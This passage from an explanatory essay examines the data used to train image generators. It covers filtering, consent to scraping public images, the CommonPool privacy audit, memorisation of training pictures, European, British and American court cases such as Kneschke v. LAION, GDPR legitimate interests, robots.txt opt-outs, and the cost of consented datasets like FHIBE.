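The category of content matters as much as the weights. Filtering suits graphic sexual acts because a classifier can detect them fairly reliably from pixels and a generator needs examples to draw them well. Whether an image is hateful depends on context. A swastika may appear in a history lesson or in propaganda, and a filter that removes both leaves the model less able to illustrate the lesson. For such images, it makes more sense to keep them in the data with accurate captions and judge each request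 and result as a whole.

Unlike a generator, a moderation tool has to recognise unsafe pictures, so its developers should keep lawful examples in the training data and label them well. An encoder like SafeR-CLIP would be a poor basis for such a tool, because its training moves the representations of unsafe pictures closer to those of safe ones. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models could tell medical text from other text but struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. An image model trained without any nudity might likewise detect that a picture was unfamiliar but be unable to distinguish breastfeeding from pornography.

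Developers can avoid this conflict by training the generator and the moderation tool on different data, unless a single model both generates and moderates images. For such a model, the language studies support keeping some difficult material with explanations attached, and relying on later training to control what the model produces.

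## Whether public images may be used without consent

Whether developers filter their data or correct the model afterwards, someone has already copied billions of pictures without asking the people who took them or appear in them. The usual defence is that developers need nobody's consent because the images are public, and anyone may copy what is public. Defenders also argue that training is only another form of reading, because the program processes each picture and then goes on to the next.

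The argument over whether public images may be used without consent combines three questions. The copyright question is whether someone may copy a work, and the person who can object is usually the photographer. The privacy question is whether someone may collect and use information about a person, and the person pictured can object. The third question is whether the use is unfair to somebody, which it may be even if both kinds of law permit it. The three answers differ from one another for a leaked medical photograph, a child's picture on a family blog, and a stock photograph on a website that bans scraping.

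### What counts as public

Every picture in a web dataset was public in the sense that a program could access it without a password. Far fewer were public in the sense that someone entitled to publish them intended them for everyone. The defence that the images were already public is true in the first sense, but it is persuasive mostly because "public" also suggests the second.

An artist who uses the name Lapine found photographs from their own medical records in LAION-5B. Lapine told the news site Ars Technica in 2022 that a doctor had taken the pictures in 2013, with permission to use them only in the medical file. It is unclear how they reached the web. The pictures were public because of a breach of confidence, which is a poor reason to copy them again. Copyright gives Lapine little protection, since it probably belongs to the doctor or the clinic.

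Consent is harder to judge for a child's picture on a family blog, because a parent chose to post it. In June 2024 the campaign group Human Rights Watch reported finding 170 photographs of Brazilian children in LAION-5B, and a month later it reported 190 of Australian children. One showed two small boys in front of a mural, with a caption that gave their full names, ages and preschool. Many of the pictures came from personal blogs or little-watched videos and did not seem to appear in ordinary web searches. The group had looked at less than 0.0001% of the dataset, probably not at random, so its counts can't be used to estimate the total.

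It is fair to tell parents who complain that they could have put the images behind a password, but that is a weak answer for the children, who had no say and will live with the consequences longest.

Hong and colleagues rely on two ideas from legal and philosophical writing about privacy. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that information should be used in ways that fit the setting in which it was shared. If someone posts pictures on a family blog, a grandmother looking at them fits that setting, but a company training an image generator on them does not. The second idea, "practical obscurity", is the protection people get when information about them is technically open but scattered and hard to find. A dataset removes that protection by putting the blog's pictures in one table with billions of others.

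A parent who deletes a picture from a blog will usually see it disappear from search results before long, because the results link to the blog, but deleting it doesn't remove the copies that dataset users have already downloaded. This difference weakens the objection that search engines also copy the whole web and few people think they need consent for it.

### The CommonPool privacy audit

Hong and colleagues downloaded the smallest version of CommonPool, a random thousandth of the full dataset, in April 2025 to find out how much personal information such data contains. They used one program to read text in the pictures and another, Microsoft's Presidio, to flag text that might contain names, addresses or identity numbers. Presidio often flagged random digits as account numbers, so the researchers checked the flagged pictures and counted only what they could confirm.

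Researchers found images of credit cards with their security codes, driving licences, passports and US social security numbers. They also confirmed 142 image-text pairs that linked someone's full name with a religion, a race or ethnicity, or a sexual orientation. One showed a high-school student at a queer event. The student had given the photograph to a news site for an article, which is not the same as agreeing to its use in training a model.

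For résumés the researchers went further and checked that the people were real:

| Step | Pictures left |
|---|---|
| Text in the picture contains a word such as "resume" or "cover letter", and the picture still downloads | 3,634 |
| The picture shows a legible résumé or cover letter that isn't an obvious fake | 805 |
| The person has an online profile or news coverage that matches in at least three details | 168 |

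Multiplying 168 by 1,000 gives about 168,000 for the full dataset, with a range of 136,000 to 200,000 after allowing for sampling error. The published figure of "at least 136,000" is the bottom of that range, and it covers only people whom the researchers could identify. Scaling up the 805 instead would give about 800,000, including some undetected fakes.

The 168 documents contain phone numbers, home addresses, dates of birth, and in some cases disabilities or criminal records. Some also include other people's details, such as a referee's phone number or the birth dates of the applicant's children. Of the 168, 134 came from three domains belonging to Bing, Pinterest and SlideShare. Someone may well have posted their own résumé to find work, but once image-hosting sites have copied it, taking down the original does not remove the copies.

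CommonPool's face-blurring tool is the main technical protection for the people pictured, and Hong and colleagues estimate that it misses real faces in at least 100 million images. The detector found 90.5% of faces when Gadre and colleagues tested it, which isn't unusually low, but missing one face in ten would leave 100 million unblurred in a dataset with a billion faces. Users can also switch the blurring off, and the coordinates that the download program uses to blur faces would also help someone collect them. Blurring doesn't remove the images' hidden metadata, which sometimes includes a full name or the exact place where the photograph was taken.

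The audit also found children's passports and birth certificates, and a picture of an unconscious child in a hospital bed with the child's full name and condition in the caption. The researchers estimate that between 272,000 and 358,000 pairs in the full dataset come from websites that belong to American certification schemes for children's privacy. Only 14 of the 315 such pairs in the sample showed a child's face, which would mean roughly 14,000 pairs showing a child's face in the full dataset.

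All these counts are probably too low, because the researchers searched mainly in English and Presidio misses personal details that don't follow a standard pattern. But the counts only cover what is in the training data, and a model doesn't necessarily reproduce a résumé it was trained on.

### The exemption for "publicly available" information

American privacy laws often partly support the defence. California's consumer privacy law doesn't cover "publicly available" information. That term originally meant government records, but a later amendment added information that a business reasonably believes the person lawfully made public, or that appeared in widely distributed media. Oregon's law has a similar exemption, but it requires a parent's consent to use non-exempt data about a child known to be under 13.

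Hong and colleagues argue that this exemption shouldn't protect indiscriminate scraping, because a scraper can't tell who put a picture online or for whom. The wording of California's amendment strengthens their argument, since a company can hardly have a reasonable belief that Lapine published the medical photographs if nobody at the company has looked at them. The company could answer that the belief is reasonable in general because most people pictured on open websites are there willingly. That may be true of résumés and shop photographs, but it gives little protection to people whose pictures were posted without their consent.

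Abolishing the exemption would create problems for journalists and historians, who also collect public information about people without their consent. A narrower rule could keep the exemption for looking up and reporting facts but withdraw it for bulk collection that nobody checks.

### When a model reproduces its training images

The comparison between training and reading is partly right. The image generator in the first version of Stable Diffusion had about 860 million parameters, which take up 1.7 gigabytes at two bytes each. LAION-5B has 2.32 billion images paired with English text. That is less than one byte per image, so the model can't contain copies of them all, though it could contain copies of a few.

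Models sometimes memorize individual pictures, mainly because those pictures are repeated in the training data. Each time a picture appears, training adjusts the model to recover it from noise slightly better. One appearance among billions has little effect on how well the model learns the details. If the same picture appears hundreds of times with the same caption, learning its details becomes an efficient way to reduce the error.

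In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested whether Stable Diffusion reproduces pictures from its training data. They took the 350,000 most duplicated pictures and generated 500 images from each one's caption. They found near-copies of about 100 of the pictures, or roughly three in every 10,000 tested, and most of those had appeared in the data at least 100 times. The researchers had chosen pictures that were likely to be copied, so the typical photograph is at much lower risk.

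Deduplication means keeping one picture from each group of near-copies. Comparing every pair is difficult because a billion pictures form about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs. For DALL·E 2, OpenAI grouped pictures with similar embeddings and compared only those in the same group. With 1,000 groups of equal size, this cuts the number of comparisons to a thousandth. A single grouping would miss near-copies placed in different groups, so OpenAI repeated the process with different groupings. Before deduplication, the company had used 50,000 training captions as prompts and found a few hundred copies of training pictures among the outputs. After retraining on the deduplicated data, it found none.

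Deduplication doesn't always work well. Carlini's group removed near-duplicates from a small standard dataset and retrained a model on the rest, and the number of pictures they could extract fell only from 1,280 to 986. They also got Google's Imagen to reproduce a few unusual pictures that had appeared only once in its training data. A leaked medical photograph is unusual, so its owner can't rely on deduplication alone. Customising a model with further training can make the leakage worse, according to research that Hong and colleagues cite.

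Developers have to download copies of data to train a model, even if the model never reproduces any of it. Comparing training to reading a web page therefore doesn't settle whether the copying was lawful, because a person can read a page without keeping a file. The lawfulness of such copying was the issue when a German photographer took LAION to court.

### Kneschke v. LAION

Robert Kneschke sells stock photographs through an agency. In the second half of 2021, LAION downloaded a preview of one of his photographs from the agency's website, used software to check that the picture matched its description, and added the link to LAION-5B. The website's terms banned access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". When Kneschke asked LAION to remove his pictures, LAION replied that it had only links, according to TechnoLlama's *LAION wins copyright infringement lawsuit in German court*.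 The finished dataset did contain only links, but LAION had needed a temporary copy of the picture for the check, which it didn't deny in court.

German copyright law has two exceptions for text and data mining, which it defines as the automated analysis of works to obtain information. The general exception is open to anyone, including companies, unless the rights holder has opted out in machine-readable form. The research exception is open to non-commercial research organisations, and rights holders can't opt out of it.

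In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's claim against LAION because the research exception applied. IPWatchdog's *German Court Says Non-Commercial AI Training Data Meets Scientific Research Exception* (2024) stresses that the dispute concerned copying a picture to build a dataset, not training a model on it. Law360 reported that the judges also suggested the agency's ban might count as machine-readable, though it was written in ordinary language. If so, a commercial company in LAION's place could have lost.

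The Hamburg Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025, and this time LAION won under both exceptions. *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), from the picture agency trade body CEPIC, gives the court's reasoning in English. LAION's check of whether pictures matched their descriptions counted as data mining because it produced information, regardless of how the dataset was later used. Kneschke hadn't shown that software could read the agency's ban in 2021. LAION also qualified as a research organisation even though companies use its data, because working openly includes making results available to everyone. Grünecker's *AI and Copyright* (2025) adds that the companies had no decisive influence over LAION.

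The decision on the ban may not apply to more recent downloads, even if the higher court upholds it, because it depends on what Kneschke could prove about software in 2021. Language models can now work out whether a website's terms forbid scraping, so the same sentence might count as machine-readable for a picture downloaded today. A photographer who doesn't want to test this in court would be safer using a standard code as well.

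Kneschke then took the case to the Federal Court of Justice, which heard it on 3 September 2026. The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a copy, so the remaining question is whether an exception justified it. According to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, Kneschke's lawyer argued that data mining means analysing large amounts of data, whereas LAION had compared one picture with one text at a time. LAION's lawyer called the check a textbook example of data mining. The wording of the law favours LAION on this point because it covers the analysis of "one or more" works.

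The court is due to announce its decision on 17 December 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). The decision may not settle the matter, because the German exceptions implement a European directive and the judges may have to refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice. If the judges disagree with the Hamburg court only about the agency's ban, LAION could still win under the research exception, but commercial developers would have to take written bans much more seriously.

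### Rulings on training itself

The main British case is the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025). Getty, a large picture agency, accused Stability AI of training Stable Diffusion on its photographs. According to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*, Getty had accepted by the trial that there was no evidence of training in the United Kingdom, and it dropped that claim. The remaining question was whether the model was itself an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had imported. The judge decided that it wasn't, because its weights had never contained Getty's pictures.

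Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* points out that several of the judge's findings favoured Getty. There was evidence that Stability AI had used Getty's pictures, probably in the United States, and the judge treated making the weights available for download in Britain as importing them. The ruling is therefore a poor precedent for the claim that training on public pictures is lawful in general. Getty's appeal reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

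A Munich court took a different view of what a model contains, in a case about OpenAI's language models. It ruled that a model that has memorised a text contains a copy of it, even though people can perceive the text only by prompting the model (LG München I, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*, 2025). The judges compared the original texts with the models' responses to simple prompts.

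The two courts don't necessarily contradict each other, since they had different evidence about different models. A photographer whose picture was among the hundred or so that Carlini's group recovered from Stable Diffusion could make a much better case in Munich than one whose picture the model never reproduces.

The same Munich court weakened the defence that the training happened in another country. In July 2026 LG München I (2026) ordered the defendant to stop copying five songs and the refrain of a sixth to train a music generator, and the order expressly covers copying in the United States. The defendant can be fined up to €250,000 for each breach. If a British judge had taken that approach, Getty might not have needed to drop its claim about training.

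An adviser to the EU's Court of Justice said in November 2026 that Google could be liable when its Gemini models reproduce news articles, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. dasTECHNO's *EuGH-Generalanwalt* (2026) reports that the opinion would leave most AI training lawful. The judges don't have to follow the opinion.

American courts ask whether the copying was "fair use", which depends partly on how far the new use differs from the original and whether it harms the original's market. The best-known decisions so far concern text. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. In 2026 an appeals court ruled against a defunct legal research company and said explicitly that the case wasn't about generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach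 Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

In August 2024, a judge allowed artists' copyright claims against Stability AI, Midjourney and others to proceed, without deciding whether training on the artists' images was fair use. Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says* reports a newer case, in which the photography company Evox Productions accuses Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt of training on at least 100,000 of its car pictures. Evox's business is licensing such pictures, so it may find market harm easier to show than an owner who doesn't license their pictures.

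### EU data protection law

Winning a copyright case doesn't give a developer the right to use information about the person in the picture. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, including information that is already public. Anyone who uses such information needs one of six legal grounds. Consent is one, but developers who scrape the web usually rely on another, "legitimate interests". To use this ground, they must have a lawful aim, need the data to achieve it, and show that the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh that aim.

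European regulators and a German court have indicated that training on personal data without consent can be lawful. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said in December 2024 that legitimate interests can justify training a model, depending on the case. It added that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. In May 2025 a court in Cologne accepted Meta's legitimate interests in a preliminary ruling and refused to stop the company from training on public Facebook and Instagram posts. That November the European Commission proposed stating in the GDPR that legitimate interests can justify AI training, and giving people an unconditional right to object.

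So consent isn't always necessary in the EU, but being public is never sufficient. The three pictures come out quite differently:

| | Leaked medical photograph | Child on a family blog | Stock photograph with a written ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | doctor or clinic probably owns it; "lawfully accessible" is doubtful | parent probably owns it; mining allowed unless the blog has a machine-readable ban | mining allowed for research; for companies, depends on the ban |
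| Data protection | health data, which needs an extra justification | legitimate interests possible, but a child's interests weigh more | legitimate interests easier to argue if an adult model posed for it |
| Who can object | the patient, who may not know | the child or a parent | the photographer, and the model separately |

The GDPR requires more than legitimate interests to justify using data about health and several other sensitive subjects. One possible justification is that the person "manifestly" made the information public. That might cover someone who posts about their own illness, but not Lapine, because someone else leaked the pictures. Research can also be a justification, with safeguards. Developers can apply these rules to medical photographs only if they can recognise them.

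The regulation also requires organisations to collect no more than they need for a stated purpose. Hong and colleagues think gathering 12.8 billion pairs in case they prove useful seems to break this rule. A developer could reply that the purpose requires this many pictures because models trained on more of them work better. That argument justifies collecting pictures in general, but not passports and hospital records, which a generator doesn't need to draw a person.

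### Opt-outs and robots.txt

If the law lets people object instead of requiring their agreement, their protection depends largely on how they can object. The most common method is robots.txt, a text file in which a website's owner lists unwanted crawlers and the pages they should avoid. To keep out OpenAI's crawler, the owner would add two lines, one naming the crawler and the other the part of the site that is off limits. Crawlers can ignore the file, and Hong and colleagues mention accusations that some AI companies' crawlers do.

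Many websites have started using robots.txt to restrict AI crawlers. The Data Provenance Initiative reported in 2024 that, within a year, such restrictions had grown to cover about 5% of the text in the C4 dataset and more than 28% of the text from its most important, actively maintained sources. Terms of service, which are written in ordinary language, restricted far more of C4, about 45%. Among images, *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, an audit of consent signals in CommonPool, found that 60% of the samples from the 50 largest domains came from websites whose terms prohibit scraping. If the Hamburg appeal court's reading stands, most of those bans had no effect on data mining in 2021.

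Common Crawl respects robots.txt, but CommonPool uses its snapshots from 2014 to 2022, and most websites began to restrict AI crawlers only in 2023. A shop that changed its file to block crawlers in 2024 is still in CommonPool's table, and CommonPool's download program doesn't check the current file. By default, the program does respect a refusal attached to an individual picture, which stopped about 51,000 downloads in the 2025 audit. But it has to request each picture to see the refusal, so the website still gets traffic its owner may have wanted to avoid.

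Some websites block the download program. In the audit, 21.4% of the links failed, 19% of them because the website refused permission (about 4% of the sample). Hong and colleagues found that some of these pictures still opened in a browser, so the websites had probably detected a crawler. Blocking is the only one of these methods that doesn't depend on crawlers complying voluntarily, though it can't remove copies that others made earlier.

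Hugging Face also works with a service called Spawning, which lets people search for their data and ask for its removal. To use it, the customer in the bicycle photograph would have to know that the dataset exists, find the picture, and repeat the process for every other dataset. Robots.txt doesn't help the customer, because only the shop's owner can edit the shop's file, and the stranger's copy on the wallpaper site would be covered by that site's own file. Opt-outs mostly give control to whoever runs the website, and for the medical photograph that may be the person who leaked it.

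### What consent costs

Sony AI's FHIBE (Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark), released in November 2025, contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. All of them agreed to the use of their images, were paid, and can withdraw later. They also reported their own gender and ancestry, so researchers testing for bias do not have to guess these from the photographs.

FHIBE is for testing models, and a few thousand pictures are enough to do that. At FHIBE's rate of about five pictures per person, a dataset the size of CommonPool would need consent from about 2.5 billion people. Consent on Sony's terms is therefore realistic for test sets and small specialised collections, but not for current pretraining.

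Licensing is cheaper because one contract can cover millions of pictures, as with the 550 million that Databricks' supplier licensed from Shutterstock's contributors. At a hypothetical price of one cent each, those would cost $5.5 million, and CommonPool's 12.8 billion would cost $128 million. A large company could afford either amount, but hardly any university could afford the larger one. Licences also come from photographers and agencies rather than the people pictured. Stock agencies usually ask people who pose for commercial pictures to sign a release, but someone who signed one in 2012 was probably thinking of advertisements rather than model training.

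The best argument for requiring consent or licensing is that it puts the work on the developers who profit. They have to find people and make them an offer, whereas an opt-out leaves millions of people to search for their own images. Consent also produces the records that make withdrawal possible, because a developer has to know whose picture it is before asking. A consent requirement would also have kept out Lapine's photographs, since anyone who asked would have learned that the permission didn't cover this use.

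The best argument for letting researchers scrape openly is that companies will go on collecting pictures in private. Because LAION published its links, Thiel could find abuse images in LAION-5B, and Girrbach and colleagues could measure how the captions in LAION-400M portray different groups. Nobody outside Midjourney can do the same with its data. If the law required consent for public datasets but outsiders couldn't check private ones, the datasets that anyone can examine would disappear. Competition would also suffer, because Meta has its users' posts and other large companies can buy licences, while a university or a start-up may have only the open web.

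This argument is strong for copying pictures to study them, but much weaker for releasing the resulting dataset to everyone. An auditor needs access to a dataset, but doesn't need it to be available for 2.2 million downloads without checks on who is downloading it. LAION already restricts Re-LAION-5B to research, though it can't easily check what users do after they download it. Tighter access would make it harder for small companies to compete, which supporters of open data reasonably count as a loss. Their case for accepting the risk of open access is weaker, though, because the risk falls on the people in the photographs rather than on them.
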